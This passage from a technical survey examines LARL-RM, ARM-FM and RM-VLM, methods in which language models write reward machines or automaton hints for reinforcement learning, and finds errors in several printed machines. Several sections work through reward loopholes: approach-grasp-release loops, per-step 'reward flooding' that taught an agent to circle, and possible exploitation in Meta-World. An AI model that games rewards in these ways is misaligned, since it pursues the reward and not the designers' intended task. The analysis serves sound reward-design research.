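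The language model is GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The first prompt tells it that it is an expert in American traffic rules and asks how to make a right turn, step by step. The answer begins with getting into the right-hand lane, signalling, and checking for traffic and pedestrians. A second prompt asks the model to map each step to the available propositions and actions. Signalling matches none of them, so some of the advice is lost at this stage. A third prompt asks for the states and transitions that the mapped steps imply. Ordinary code then assembles the DFA, adding one state for each instruction and making the last state the accepting one.

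For harder tasks, LARL-RM uses a single prompt instead. It contains several example DFAs with descriptions, which need not be about driving, and an instruction to reason step by step and write a DFA for the new task. With this prompt, the model also has to choose the propositions.

A list of instructions describes one way of doing a job, so an automaton built from it is liable to reject other ways. This happened in the second of the two case studies.

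### How the hint enters the learning

While the agent trains, LARL-RM maintains two automata: the language model's DFA, D, and a reward machine that the algorithm infers from experience and uses as the agent's memory. After each episode, the algorithm compares the rewards this machine predicts for the trace with the rewards the environment gave. If they differ, it stores the trace, infers a new machine, and resets the agent's value estimates. The new machine must reproduce the rewards on every stored trace and be compatible with D. A logic solver finds a machine with the fewest states that meets both conditions by trying one state, then two, and so on.

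The compatibility condition reads as follows. D is compatible with a reward machine if, for every trace l₁…l_k on which the machine pays rewards r₁…r_k,

r_k > 0 implies that D accepts l₁…l_k.

D must accept every trace whose last step earns a positive reward, but a trace that D accepts need not earn one. Neider and colleagues give hints the same meaning.

Suppose the hint for the coffee task is F(mail ∧ F office), with "mail" written in place of "coffee". Every machine the algorithm infers under this hint gives no reward for reaching the office until the agent has visited the mail room. Eventually the agent happens to fetch coffee and walk to the office without passing the mail room, and the environment gives a reward of 1. The current machine predicted 0, so the algorithm stores the trace. The algorithm also finds that D rejects this rewarded trace, which proves that D is incompatible with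 the true reward.

LARL-RM then adds the contradicting trace to the prompt and asks the model for a new DFA. Each request counts against a fixed query budget. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm ignores any remaining incompatible hint and learns from traces alone, as it would without a language model.

### The test catches only over-restrictive hints

Let P be the set of traces whose last step earns a positive reward from the environment. The compatibility condition requires P to be a subset of L(D), the set of traces D accepts. A hint therefore fails exactly when it is over-restrictive, if we treat P as the set of intended traces. D can also accept any number of traces whose last step earns no positive reward and still pass.

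A DFA that accepts every trace is compatible with every reward machine, because no rewarded trace can fall outside it. As a hint it is useless, since it rules nothing out, but no experience will ever contradict it. In the coffee task, the hint F office also passes the test, although it omits the coffee. The "mail" hint is both too permissive and too strict, and the test catches it only because it rejects ordinary coffee deliveries.

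An over-permissive hint does little damage in this set-up because the agent still receives the true reward. Suppose the hint is F office and the inferred machine gives a reward of 1 for any arrival at the office. When the agent arrives empty-handed, the environment gives 0. Because the prediction was wrong, the algorithm stores the trace and from then on rejects any machine that rewards it. This corrects the error in the machine without changing the hint.

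*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Non-Cooperative Stochastic Games Using Large Language Models* (Meshkat Alsadat and Xu, 2024) extends the method to two competing agents, and its pseudocode gives stronger protection against errors in the inferred machine. Each agent takes its memory state from the inferred machine but updates its value estimates with rewards from the true machine. An unrewarded walk to the office therefore never counts as a success, even before the algorithm has corrected the inferred machine.

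At least two of the hints in these experiments appear to have been over-permissive. In the first driving study, the true machine rewards reaching J and then b, but the researchers print the language model's DFA as {J ∧ g ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬p}. In the shorthand of Neider and colleagues, this means "eventually J, with a green light, no car and no pedestrian", which omits the destination, b. In the two-agent study, which uses a game resembling Pac-Man, each player has to visit its own powerhouse, then its opponent's, and then conquer the opponent's base. GPT-4o produced automata that list the two powerhouses but omit the base. Both hints counted as compatible, and both sped up learning. No agent exploited the missing stage, and none could have gained by doing so, because the environment gave no reward until the whole task was done.

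Neider and colleagues measured how much learning suffers when hints are loose, using a version of OfficeWorld where the agent has to visit b, then d, then b again, and finally g. Each hint in the table requires the listed places in that order. All but the last are over-permissive because they accept traces that don't complete the task.

| Hint | Training steps (median, thousands) | Time spent inferring machines (median, seconds) | Machines inferred (average) |
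|---|---|---|---|
| None | 454.5 | 149.0 | 6.1 |
| b | 307.5 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| b, d | 189.0 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

These figures come from 30 runs per hint. Leaving the last stage out of the hint did almost no harm. The least helpful hint named only the final place, g. The agent still needed fewer training steps with it than with no hint, but inferring machines took longer, and Neider and colleagues noticed that the algorithm stored many more traces. They also tried incorrect hints and report, without figures, that the algorithm quickly discarded them and reached an optimal policy.

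A hint can even help by rejecting traces that cannot happen. In the second experiment, a taxi has to carry a passenger from A to B, and the proposition "the passenger is standing at B" becomes true only on success. Without a hint, the smallest consistent machine gives a reward of 1 when that proposition is true and records nothing else. This machine is correct on every possible trace, but its state does not show whether the passenger is on board, and the agent never reached the optimal reward. The hint "the taxi has stood at A with no passenger waiting" forced the machine to record the pick-up, and the agent then reached the optimal reward. This hint rejects a trace in which the passenger is at B but the taxi has never stood at A with no passenger waiting. That trace is impossible in this environment, so the compatibility test has to cover only traces the environment allows.

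### The two driving studies

Both studies use the simulated car and average five independent runs for each condition. In the first, the car has to go through J to b. The researchers ran LARL-RM with a compatible DFA and with an incompatible one, and compared both with learning from traces alone. With the compatible DFA, the agent reached the best policy sooner than it did from traces alone.

The test with an incompatible hint shows what the repair step contributes. When the researchers switched off prompt updates, so that the algorithm never requested a replacement hint, they found that training could take longer than with no hint. This is plausible because, until a rewarded trace exposes the error, the algorithm considers only machines that give no reward for such a trace. With updates on, the researchers say the agent has a better chance of beating the no-hint learner, which is a weaker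 claim than that it did so in every run.

In the second study, the car can take several routes to the destination, and the true reward machine gives a reward for arriving safely at b by any of them. The language model's DFA, {J, b ∧ g ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬p}, allows only the route through J. When the car reached b another way, it earned a reward on a trace the DFA rejected. LARL-RM added this trace to the prompt, and the model then produced {b ∧ g ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬p}, which omits J. In this study, the agent learned faster than the no-hint learner whether or not the first DFA was compatible.

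The researchers describe a very similar DFA, which also sends the car through J, as equivalent to the true machine because it picks out a subset of the successful routes. This contradicts their own definition, under which a DFA that accepts only a subset of the rewarded traces is incompatible.

Using the route-bound DFA as a reward would have been a fairly mild error. The car would still arrive, but it would always go through J, however long the detour. The hint in the first study passed the test but would have made a much worse reward, because the car would be rewarded before it got near its destination.

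Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues claim a 30 per cent speed-up over the two studies, but they present the results as averaged learning curves and don't say which comparison the figure comes from. With five runs per condition and a two-stage task, the figure is best read as a sign that the hints helped. The OfficeWorld experiment offers a rough comparison: a hint naming only the first of four places reduced training steps by 32 per cent.

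### What repair by counterexample can fix

Every trace that goes back into the prompt is one that the DFA rejected but should have accepted, so repair can only push the hint towards accepting more. In the second driving study, this produced exactly the right automaton. But in general, a model that responded to every such trace by deleting a requirement would end up with a hint that always passes the check but is useless.

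The follow-up by Meshkat Alsadat and Xu contains an error, probably a misprint, that would make this worse if taken literally. Their definition requires a reward above 0, but in the pseudocode a rejected trace triggers a request for a new DFA if its reward is at least 0. Traces that the DFA was right to reject would then be sent back to the language model.

In the same paper, GPT-4o hallucinated about once in every seven or eight queries on tasks whose reward machines had five to seven states, which gives some idea of how often repair is necessary. The researchers allowed 20 queries for each automaton and found that a limit of 3 was occasionally too low. If failures were independent and had a probability of 1/7, three in a row would happen about 0.3 per cent of the time and twenty in a row practically never. They probably aren't independent, since the researchers warn that with an unsuitable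 prompt the model may never produce a usable DFA, however many queries are allowed. If "hallucinated" means that the DFA failed the compatibility test, the rate excludes all over-permissive DFAs.

### The convergence lemma

However bad the language model's answers are, LARL-RM comes with a proof that it eventually learns the right machine. The proof treats the model as an adversary that may return the worst possible DFA every time. Let |M| be the number of environment states, |A| the number of states in the true reward machine, and n the number of states in the largest DFA the model produces. The lemma sets

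m = max{2 · |M| · (|A| + 1) · n, |M| · (|A| + 1)²}.

If episodes are at least m steps long, the algorithm learns, with probability 1 in the limit of endless training, a machine equivalent to the true one on every trace the environment allows. It then converges to an optimal policy, by the corresponding result for Q-learning with reward machines.

If there are 30 environment states, the true machine has 3 states and the DFA has 4, the first term is 2 · 30 · 4 · 4 = 960 and the second is 30 · 4² = 480. The episodes then need 960 steps, the larger of the two.

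The first term comes from the search for a trace that contradicts an incorrect hint. A single automaton can track the environment, the true machine and the hint together. Its number of states is the product of |M| for the environment, |A| + 1 for the true machine (the extra state absorbs impossible combinations of labels and rewards), n for the hint, and 2 to record whether the latest reward was positive. If a contradicting trace visits the same combined state twice, removing the steps between the two visits leaves a shorter trace that still contradicts the hint. The shortest contradicting trace therefore has at most as many steps as there are combined states, which is 960 here. The second term covers the search for a trace on which the inferred machine and the true one give different rewards. The inferred machine never needs more states than the true one, because the algorithm always takes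 the smallest machine that fits.

If the environment allowed every conceivable trace, this argument would work without tracking the environment's states. For that case, Neider and colleagues give the bound max{|M|, 2 · (|A| + 1) · n}, which is 32 steps with the same numbers.

The proof still holds when hints are over-permissive. The budget limits the number of DFAs, and LARL-RM eventually discards those that are incompatible with the real rewards. It keeps a compatible DFA permanently, however permissive, and uses the stored traces to learn what that DFA leaves open.

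The lemma bounds the length of an episode but not the number of episodes. Suppose the car chooses one of its five actions at random on a tenth of its steps. Any action it would not otherwise take then has a probability of 0.02 on any given step. A particular trace that requires five such actions occurs in at most 0.02⁵ of episodes, or about 3 in a billion. Several traces may expose the same error, which makes it more likely to be found, but a proof about the limit gives little assurance about a training run of ordinary length. Designers also can't compute m in advance, because it depends on the size of the machine they are trying to learn.

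### What the guarantee needs

The argument assumes that the environment gives the true reward in every episode, from a source independent of the language model. It also assumes that some reward machine over the chosen propositions can express that reward, and that the labels are accurate. If a faulty sensor makes the same trace receive a reward of 1 in one episode and 0 in another, no machine can reproduce both. The true reward may still be flawed. LARL-RM learns whatever reward the environment gives, so if the designer's original reward contains a loophole, the inferred machine will contain it too.

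These conditions limit the method to tasks where the designer already has a working reward, for instance in a simulator, and wants the agent to learn faster. Many designers turn to a language model because they have no such reward, and they want to use the generated automaton to reward the agent directly.

LARL-RM detects errors by comparing predicted rewards with observed ones. If the observed rewards come from the generated automaton, the two always agree once the learner has copied it. The compatibility test can't find errors either, because the rewarded traces are then by definition the ones the automaton accepts. No trace contradicts the automaton, so nothing goes back into the prompt. The agent still converges to an optimal policy for the generated automaton, but the guarantee no longer covers the intended task. If the car in the first driving study were rewarded according to the generated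 DFA, it would learn to reach J on a green light and would have no reason to drive on to b.

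## ARM-FM: a language model writes the whole reward machine

Unlike LARL-RM, *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model's automaton to reward the agent. The language model also writes the labelling functions and a plain-English instruction for each state. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and the 2026 revision has an appendix of machines and code, several of which contain errors.

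The environment's own reward stays in place. At each step, the agent receives

R_total = R + R_RM,

where R comes from the environment and R_RM from the generated machine. In these experiments R arrives only when the agent completes the task, so an untrained agent may never see it. The machine supplies smaller rewards along the way. A machine that forgets the last stage of a task therefore does limited harm, because the environment still rewards that stage. But a badly placed intermediate reward goes straight into the return.

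### From prompt to machine

One of the simplest tasks is DoorKey, from a collection of small grid worlds called MiniGrid. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. The language model receives a picture of the environment and a prompt that lists the objects, the actions and the mission. The prompt also includes instructions to use as few states as possible, define events as yes-or-no conditions, and add intermediate rewards that guide the agent.

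A second model, the critic, reviews the draft against a checklist. For example, progress should bring a reward, setbacks should bring a penalty or at least no reward, and the size of the rewards should not encourage reward hacking. The critic either approves the machine or lists changes, and the first model revises it. A person can take over from the critic in any round.

The labelling functions go through a similar loop. The model receives the finished machine and a list of the simulator attributes it may use, and writes one short Python function for each event.

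Finally, software turns each state's instruction into a vector, which the policy receives along with its observation. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" produce similar vectors, so the agent can reuse what it learned from one on the other.

### The UnlockToUnlock machine

In UnlockToUnlock, the key to the last room lies behind another locked door. GPT-4o wrote this machine:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
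|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | yellow key in hand | u1 | 0.1 |
| u1 | yellow door open | u2 | 0.2 |
| u1 | yellow key not in hand | u0 | −0.1 |
| u2 | red key in hand | u3 | 0.1 |
| u3 | red door open | u4 | 0.2 |
| u3 | red key not in hand | u2 | −0.1 |
| u4 | agent in the goal room | u5 | 0.3 |
| u4 | ball in hand | u5 | 1 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. An agent that follows the plan collects 0.6 by the time it opens the red door.

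Most of the labelling code is straightforward. The function for "yellow key in hand" checks whether the agent is carrying an object of type "key" and colour "yellow". The function for "yellow door open" searches the whole grid for a yellow door and checks whether it is open. Both functions hard-code the colour, so the machine would never leave u0 on a map where the first key is blue.

The function for "agent in the goal room" returns true if the agent's column number is below 5. In a comment above that line, GPT-4o called it an "example check". The check works if the goal room occupies the left edge of the map. If the goal room is elsewhere, the function could return true when the agent is in another room, or false when the agent is in the goal room.

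The last two rows of the table also conflict. The reward of 1 suggests that the ball is the real goal, but the agent normally has to enter the room to reach it. When it enters, it receives 0.3 and the machine moves to u5, where nothing earns a reward. The agent can therefore earn the 1 only if the ball is within reach of the doorway. If this machine were the only source of reward, the agent would have no reason to pick up the ball once inside. The environment's own reward provides that reason, and the trained agent did complete the task.

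In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a hidden key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The machine for this task has a related gap. It enters its final state when the red door opens, before the agent has reached anything behind it. The code includes a function called "reached_goal", but no transition uses it. The critic's instructions forbid unused functions, so either the critic missed this one or the generator kept it after the critic flagged it.

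The diamond machine has the most obvious errors. The agent has to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond in Craftium, a three-dimensional world resembling Minecraft. The transitions follow that order through five states, but the machine declares only four. All four rewards are attached to transitions out of the first state, and three of those transitions don't exist. As written, the machine gives 0.25 for wood and nothing afterwards. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the software may have looked up rewards differently, or the printed machine may not be the one used in training.

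### Results in three environments

Creus Castanver and colleagues report their main results as curves averaged over three random seeds, meaning three training runs with different random numbers.

In MiniGrid, ARM-FM added the generated machines to DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. It compared this agent with plain DQN, with DQN plus a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations, and with a language model that chose the actions itself. The agent with the machine did best on DoorKey at every grid size, on fixed maps and on maps that changed each episode. On UnlockToUnlock, KeyCorridor and a task with a blocked door, it reached near-perfect reward while the others made no progress. In UnlockToUnlock, its success on the actual task rose sharply only after it had learned to collect the machine's rewards.

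In Craftium, the agent with the machine consistently obtained the diamond. The same learning algorithm without the machine made minimal progress.

The third test used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as placing a puck on a shelf. On most of the five tasks, success rates were higher with the reward machine than with the environment's reward alone. The researchers improved results further by tuning the training settings for one task and, on most tasks, by adding an exploration bonus.

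These comparisons show that the generated machines helped agents learn tasks with very rare rewards, but not how close the machines came to what an expert would have written. RM-VLM, a later system, makes that comparison directly. The agents with machines also had more information than plain DQN, because the labelling functions read the simulator's internal state and the instruction vectors passed the results to the policy.

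The researchers list whether people helped with each of seven environments or groups of tasks, and people helped with three. The first KeyCorridor machine gave too few intermediate rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms. Another machine had no transition for dropping a key. In Meta-World, a person rescaled the rewards.

### A language model judges 1,000 machines

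The researchers tested how often language models get the reward machine, labelling code and instructions all correct. They used 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, which generates grid-world tasks by combining rules and goals. In one task, placing a blue pyramid next to a purple square produces a red circle, which the agent must carry to a green goal. Open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families wrote all three parts, and another model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether they were correct.

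Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B was among the most reliable. Error rates also differed between the automaton's structure and its code. Mistral-Small, for example, was better at writing a valid automaton than at writing correct labelling functions. The paper gives the rates only in a chart.

A score for structure alone can be misleading, because a usable reward needs both a correct structure and correct labelling code. In an invented example, if a model got 90 per cent of its structures and 80 per cent of its labelling code right, and the two kinds of failure were independent, 72 per cent of its machines would work.

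A judge like this should notice a missing stage, an event without a function, or stages in the wrong order. But it reads the code without running it, so it has to infer what "column below 5" means on a particular map. It may also misinterpret a task in the same way as the generator. The judge wrote none of the machines, but it belongs to the same Qwen3 family as one of the best-rated generators, which could have favoured that model. The researchers do not report comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts or with the results of running the code.

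Without that comparison, nobody can convert the judge's scores into an error rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70 per cent of the machines are correct, and that the judge approves 95 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the faulty ones. It would then approve 75.5 per cent of all the machines, and about one in eight of those would be faulty.

A short program can find some errors without a judge, such as an undeclared state, a reward on a transition that doesn't exist, or a function that no transition uses. The published appendix contains all three of these errors.

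### When intermediate rewards leave the best policy unchanged

The appendix also offers a guarantee. It states that the best policy for an agent trained with a generated machine is also the best policy for the original task, under two assumptions:

- No loop through the machine's states has a positive total reward.
- The reward for reaching the final state is larger than everything the agent could collect without reaching it.

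The first assumption stops the agent from earning the same reward over and over. Suppose, as an illustration, that a machine gives 0.1 whenever the agent picks up a key, and that dropping the key resets the machine at no cost. The agent can pick up the key and drop it on alternate steps. With γ = 0.99, doing this for ever has a return of

0.1 · (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.0.

Finishing a task at step 20 for a reward of 1 gives a return of 0.99^20, or about 0.82. The agent exceeds that return with its ninth pick-up, so even a fairly tight limit on episode length would not remove the incentive.

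A repair could easily introduce a loop like this. When a person asked for the missing transition for a dropped key, the corrected machine needed a penalty as well as a reset. The UnlockToUnlock machine has both, with a penalty of 0.1 for losing the key. Picking up the key and dropping it forever is then worth about 0.05, less than the 0.1 for picking it up once and keeping it.

Creus Castanver and colleagues say that all their machines satisfy the proposition's condition on loops. The printed Meta-World machine does not. Its first four states are:

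- u0: the gripper is away from the object
- u1: the gripper is near the object
- u2: the gripper is holding the object
- u3: the object is near its destination

The transition from u0 to u1 gives a reward of 0.20, and grasping the object gives another 0.40. Letting go gives a reward of −0.40 and returns the machine to u0, so the agent keeps the 0.20. The gripper is still next to the object, so the agent immediately receives another 0.20 for getting near it. Each loop of approaching, grasping and releasing therefore has a total reward of +0.20.

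The loop is worth exploiting only if the arm moves fast enough. If each of its three transitions took one step, repeating it for ever would be worth about 6.9 with γ = 0.99, while a completed task earns at most 2.9 from the machine. If the loop took 20 steps, with the grasp at step 10 and the release at step 19, repeating it would be worth only about 1.3. The agent would then do better to finish the task, since a delivery that grasps the object at step 10, brings it near the goal at step 30 and finishes at step 35 would be worth about 2.2. These timings are illustrative. The agents in the experiments often succeeded, so they evidently did not all settle into the loop. If the penalty for letting go were raised to 0.60, the loop's rewards would add up to zero for an agent that approached the object first.

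The second assumption also fails for some printed machines if it is applied to the machine's own last reward. The KeyCorridor machine gives 0.5 for its last transition, after up to 0.55 in earlier rewards. In UnlockToUnlock, entering the goal room earns 0.3, after 0.6 in earlier rewards. Adding the environment's own reward of about 1 would make the assumption hold, which is another reason to use these machines only with that reward.

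Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee can fail in a discounted task. For example, an agent might be able to walk straight to a goal in 10 steps, or take 14 steps and pick up an unnecessary key at step 5. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the direct route is better, with a discounted return of 0.90 against 0.87. A single bonus of 0.1 for the key raises the longer route's return to 0.96. The detour is then the best policy, even though the machine has no loop and the final reward is much larger than the bonus. The agent still reaches the goal, which is probably what most designers care about.

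### Potential-based shaping

Designers can avoid both problems by adding intermediate rewards in a particular form. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known faults to intermediate rewards that lacked this form. In a famous example from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent earned rewards for progress towards a goal, so it learned to ride in circles and collect them repeatedly (Klassen, 2016, slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

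The remedy is to give every state a number, its potential Φ, which estimates how close the agent is to finishing. A move from state u to state u′ then earns the extra reward

F = γ · Φ(u′) − Φ(u).

For UnlockToUnlock, let the potentials of u0 to u4 be 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. If γ were 1, the differences between them would equal the first six rewards in the table. With γ = 0.99, picking up the yellow key earns 0.99 · 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. Dropping it one step later gives −0.1, which discounting turns into −0.099. The two rewards cancel, so repeating the loop earns nothing.

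Holding on to the key also brings a small penalty. At each step in u1, the agent receives 0.99 · 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.001. If it picks up the key and then waits forever, the discounted penalties add up to exactly the 0.099 it gained. In ARM-FM, the agent keeps its 0.1 however long it waits.

The cancellation works for every route. Over an episode of T steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted sum of the extra rewards reduces to

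γ^T · Φ(u_T) − Φ(u_0).

The agent can't influence the potential of the starting state, Φ(u_0). If the last state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards add the same amount to every policy's return and don't change how the policies rank, so the detour for an unnecessary key stops being attractive.

The potential of the terminal state therefore matters, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) repeats the requirement that it be zero when episodes have a finite length. In UnlockToUnlock, reaching u5 then removes the 0.6 of accumulated potential, but a task reward of 1 still makes finishing worthwhile. The potential must also be set to zero when an episode stops at a time limit, or the agent keeps credit for the stage it had reached.

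If that requirement is met, wrong potentials don't change which policy is best, though they may slow learning. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. It is therefore safer to ask a language model for potentials than for rewards.

The potentials can also come from the machine itself. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine's states as a small decision problem, compute the value of each state, and derive the potentials from those values. Their method works only for machines that give fixed rewards on their transitions, because it ignores what is happening in the environment.

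None of this corrects the underlying task reward. If the machine also supplies that reward, and gives it for entering the room instead of picking up the ball, potential-based shaping would help the agent learn more quickly to enter the room.

### The closest case to an exploited machine

No one appears to have published a case of an agent exploiting a loophole in a reward machine that a language model wrote. The closest is a short note about Meta-World in the ARM-FM appendix. With the first set of reward values, agents got stuck in behaviour such as grasping the object without moving it to its destination. The agents improved after a person rescaled some of the rewards without changing the events.

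The researchers call this behaviour a local optimum, which usually means that the agent settled on a mediocre policy although a better one existed. In that case, the reward still favoured delivery, but the agent failed to discover it. If holding the object earned more than delivering it, the agent had instead found a loophole. The appendix doesn't print the original values, so readers can't tell which happened. Published papers also tend to show the machine that worked, so the absence of reported cases is weak evidence of how often earlier drafts misled an agent.

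### Generated reward functions, a related failure

There is clearer evidence about reward functions that language models write as ordinary code, without an automaton. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python functions for nine MiniGrid tasks and four tasks with simulated robots or runners. The functions could store information between steps, for instance to give a bonus only once.

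One function for an 8-by-8 version of DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5 per cent of the time. Fifty forward steps give as much reward as reaching a goal worth 1. The researchers call this reward flooding, because frequent small rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. But agents with no intermediate rewards succeeded only 2.3 per cent of the time on this task, so the circling agent may have reached the goal too rarely to learn which behaviour gave more reward.

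A reward machine could have the same fault if it rewarded the agent for staying in a state. Another of Haiku's functions gave 0.01 per step for holding the key before the door was open. In an automaton, this would be a reward on the transition from "has key" back to itself. With γ = 0.99, holding the key forever would be worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as the goal. None of the printed ARM-FM machines includes such a reward, though their format allows it.

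The other common failure was misreading the interface. Some functions used the wrong action numbers or relied on information the simulator did not provide. These errors disappeared when the prompt described the interface completely, as the ARM-FM prompt is also meant to do. An automatic check confirmed that the new functions used only valid action numbers and documented fields. Such a check would still accept "column below 5", which is valid code with a doubtful meaning.

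Better prompts and newer models did not remove the unreliability. With the complete prompt and a single attempt, agents trained on Claude Opus 5's functions solved DoorKey 91.1 per cent of the time and KeyCorridor 84.2 per cent. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 99.5 and 62.7 per cent. A generated reward could also lower performance. On a task that involves crossing lava, agents trained on Haiku's first attempts succeeded 38.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for agents trained on the environment's reward alone.

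To measure where the variation came from, Wang and colleagues also trained agents on every combination of five generated functions and five random seeds. On the larger DoorKey task, differences between the functions accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in success, with a wide interval of 66 to 100 per cent. The training seed accounted for almost none. This is a reason for caution about ARM-FM's error bars. Its appendix prints one machine per MiniGrid task, and the three seeds repeat the training, so the bars probably give little indication of how a second machine from the same prompt would perform.

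To catch flooding, the researchers flagged any function under which the agent's average return exceeded 0.5 while its success rate was below 20 per cent. They then told the language model about the problem and asked for a revision. The full procedure, which also gave other feedback, raised success on the larger DoorKey task from 58.3 to 97.6 per cent. But in a smaller test on KeyCorridor, with three seeds, switching off the flooding warning raised success from 71 to 100 per cent, which suggests that false alarms had led the model to spoil good functions. On the running tasks, which have no definition of success, the warning fired every time. A designer could apply the same test to a generated reward machine, provided they can measure success without using the machine's final state.

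## RM-VLM: generated machines compared with expert ones, and events read from images

The labelling code in ARM-FM looks up facts such as "the agent is holding a yellow key" in the simulator's internal state, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) gets these facts from images. A language model writes the propositions and the reward machine from an English command. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then acts as the labelling function by deciding which propositions hold in each image. Parac and Ardon used Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, for both.

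Dividing the work this way helps a great deal. In one grid task, the agent has to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. Agents trained on Gemma's judgements of when the task was complete, based on whole recordings, succeeded in 14 per cent of episodes. When a reward machine kept track of the order and Gemma judged only single events, agents succeeded in every episode.

Either the machine or the labels can still be wrong, and Parac and Ardon tested the two separately.

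### The comparison with an expert's machines

The study has twelve tasks, four in each of three simulated environments:

- GeoGrid is an 8-by-8 grid with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. Its tasks come from Li and colleagues and include the six-object task that ChatGPT-4o failed.
- OGBench-Scene has a robot arm, a drawer, a window, a cube, and two buttons that lock the drawer and the window.
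- MiniWorld-Pickup gives the agent a first-person view of a room where it collects coloured boxes and balls.

The model wrote ten machines for each task, and the researchers compared each one with a machine written by an expert. Two machines counted as equivalent if they had the same set of minimal accepting label sequences up to length 15. One GeoGrid task repeats forever and has no accepting state, so for that task they compared the sequences that complete one cycle.

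Parac and Ardon don't define "minimal", and the test is much stricter on one reading than on another. For example, one GeoGrid task is to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order without stepping on any triangle. A machine that requires the red, blue and green circles in order, but has no transition that ends the episode on a triangle, would accept a walk over the red triangle followed by the three circles. The expert's machine rejects that walk.

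If "minimal" means that the machine has not accepted at an earlier step, this walk is on the faulty machine's list and the test catches the error. If it means that no step can be left out, the walk is not on the list, because the triangle is unnecessary. Both machines then have the same single minimal sequence, the three circles, so the test misses the lack of a prohibition. An agent trained on the faulty machine would cut across triangles whenever that was shorter.

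The test also does not check rewards. The prompt specifies a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state and −1 for leaving it, so that closing a drawer cancels the reward for opening it. A machine without the −1 would accept the same sequences. If it gave separate rewards for the drawer and the window, the agent could open and close the drawer repeatedly and collect 1 each time.

### One prompt or one machine per subtask

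The researchers prompted the model in two ways. In the first, the model splits the task into independent subtasks and writes a small machine for each, and ordinary software combines them. In the second, the model writes a single machine for the whole task. They also tested the first way with propositions the model invented.

| Task | Given propositions, one machine per subtask | Given propositions, single machine | Generated propositions, one machine per subtask |
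|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, four tasks | 40/40 | 40/40 | 40/40 |
| Open the drawer and the window | 10/10 | 0/10 | 8/10 |
| Close both, then lock both | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup, four tasks | 40/40 | 37/40 | 36/40 |
| Total | 120/120 | 87/120 | 114/120 |

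The single prompt failed every time on three robot tasks. Parac and Ardon observe that these tasks have several valid orders, but that can't fully explain the failures. The six-object GeoGrid task also has several valid orders (either red object may come first, for example), and the single prompt succeeded on it all ten times. Parac and Ardon don't print the failing machines or classify their errors.

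In the robot tasks, unlike the others, the agent can undo its progress. A drawer can close again, so a machine that tracks the drawer needs transitions that lead backwards. Putting the cube in the drawer also involves reversible steps, but their order is fixed, and the single prompt always got this task right. The three failures are the only robot tasks that combine reversible steps with a free choice of order.

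Such tasks need a large machine. The drawer and the window can each be locked, unlocked or open, which gives nine combinations and more than 20 transitions between them. Separate machines for the drawer and the window would need only three states and about four transitions each. The size of the combined machine makes mistakes more likely, but it doesn't show which mistakes the model made.

For an agent, the kind of mistake matters more than the score of 0 out of 10, which any of the following three machines would get. A machine that allowed only "drawer first, then window" would be over-restrictive, but an agent trained on it would open them in that order. A machine that did not check whether the drawer was still open would be over-permissive, but the agent would gain nothing from closing it again. A machine that accepted as soon as either was open would have a loophole that the agent could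 exploit by opening only one.

The six failures with generated propositions are less worrying because software can detect them before training starts. All six were malformed machines, for example ones in which two transitions out of the same state could apply at once. Most of GPT-4o's wrong aerospace formulas were grammatical, so a similar check would not catch them.

### What a score of 120 out of 120 is worth

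Ten attempts at the same task provide little evidence about performance on another. As an illustration, if the twelve tasks were a random sample from a larger collection, success on all twelve would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with failure on up to 22 per cent of that collection.

The prompts also contain much advice specific to each environment. The GeoGrid prompt explains that a condition mentioning only "red" matches two objects, and tells the model to add the shape when it has to track them separately. The robot prompt lists which conditions are reversible. A designer with a new environment would have to write this advice first, and would have no expert machines to use in checking whether it was complete.

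Some of the advice in the prompt also determines how to interpret the English command. For MiniWorld-Pickup, the prompt includes the rule that if a task sets a strict order, any pickup other than the next expected one should end in rejection. An agent told to pick up "the red box, then the green box, then the blue box" therefore fails if it collects a ball on the way, even though the command doesn't forbid that. Agreement between the generated machine and the expert one shows only that they are based on the same interpretation of the command.

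Generated propositions also make the comparison harder, because the two machines then use different vocabularies. For GeoGrid, the model produced six propositions, one per object, while the expert had three colours and two shapes. The same model translated its propositions into the expert's, so a translation mistake could hide a mistake in the machine or make a correct machine look wrong.

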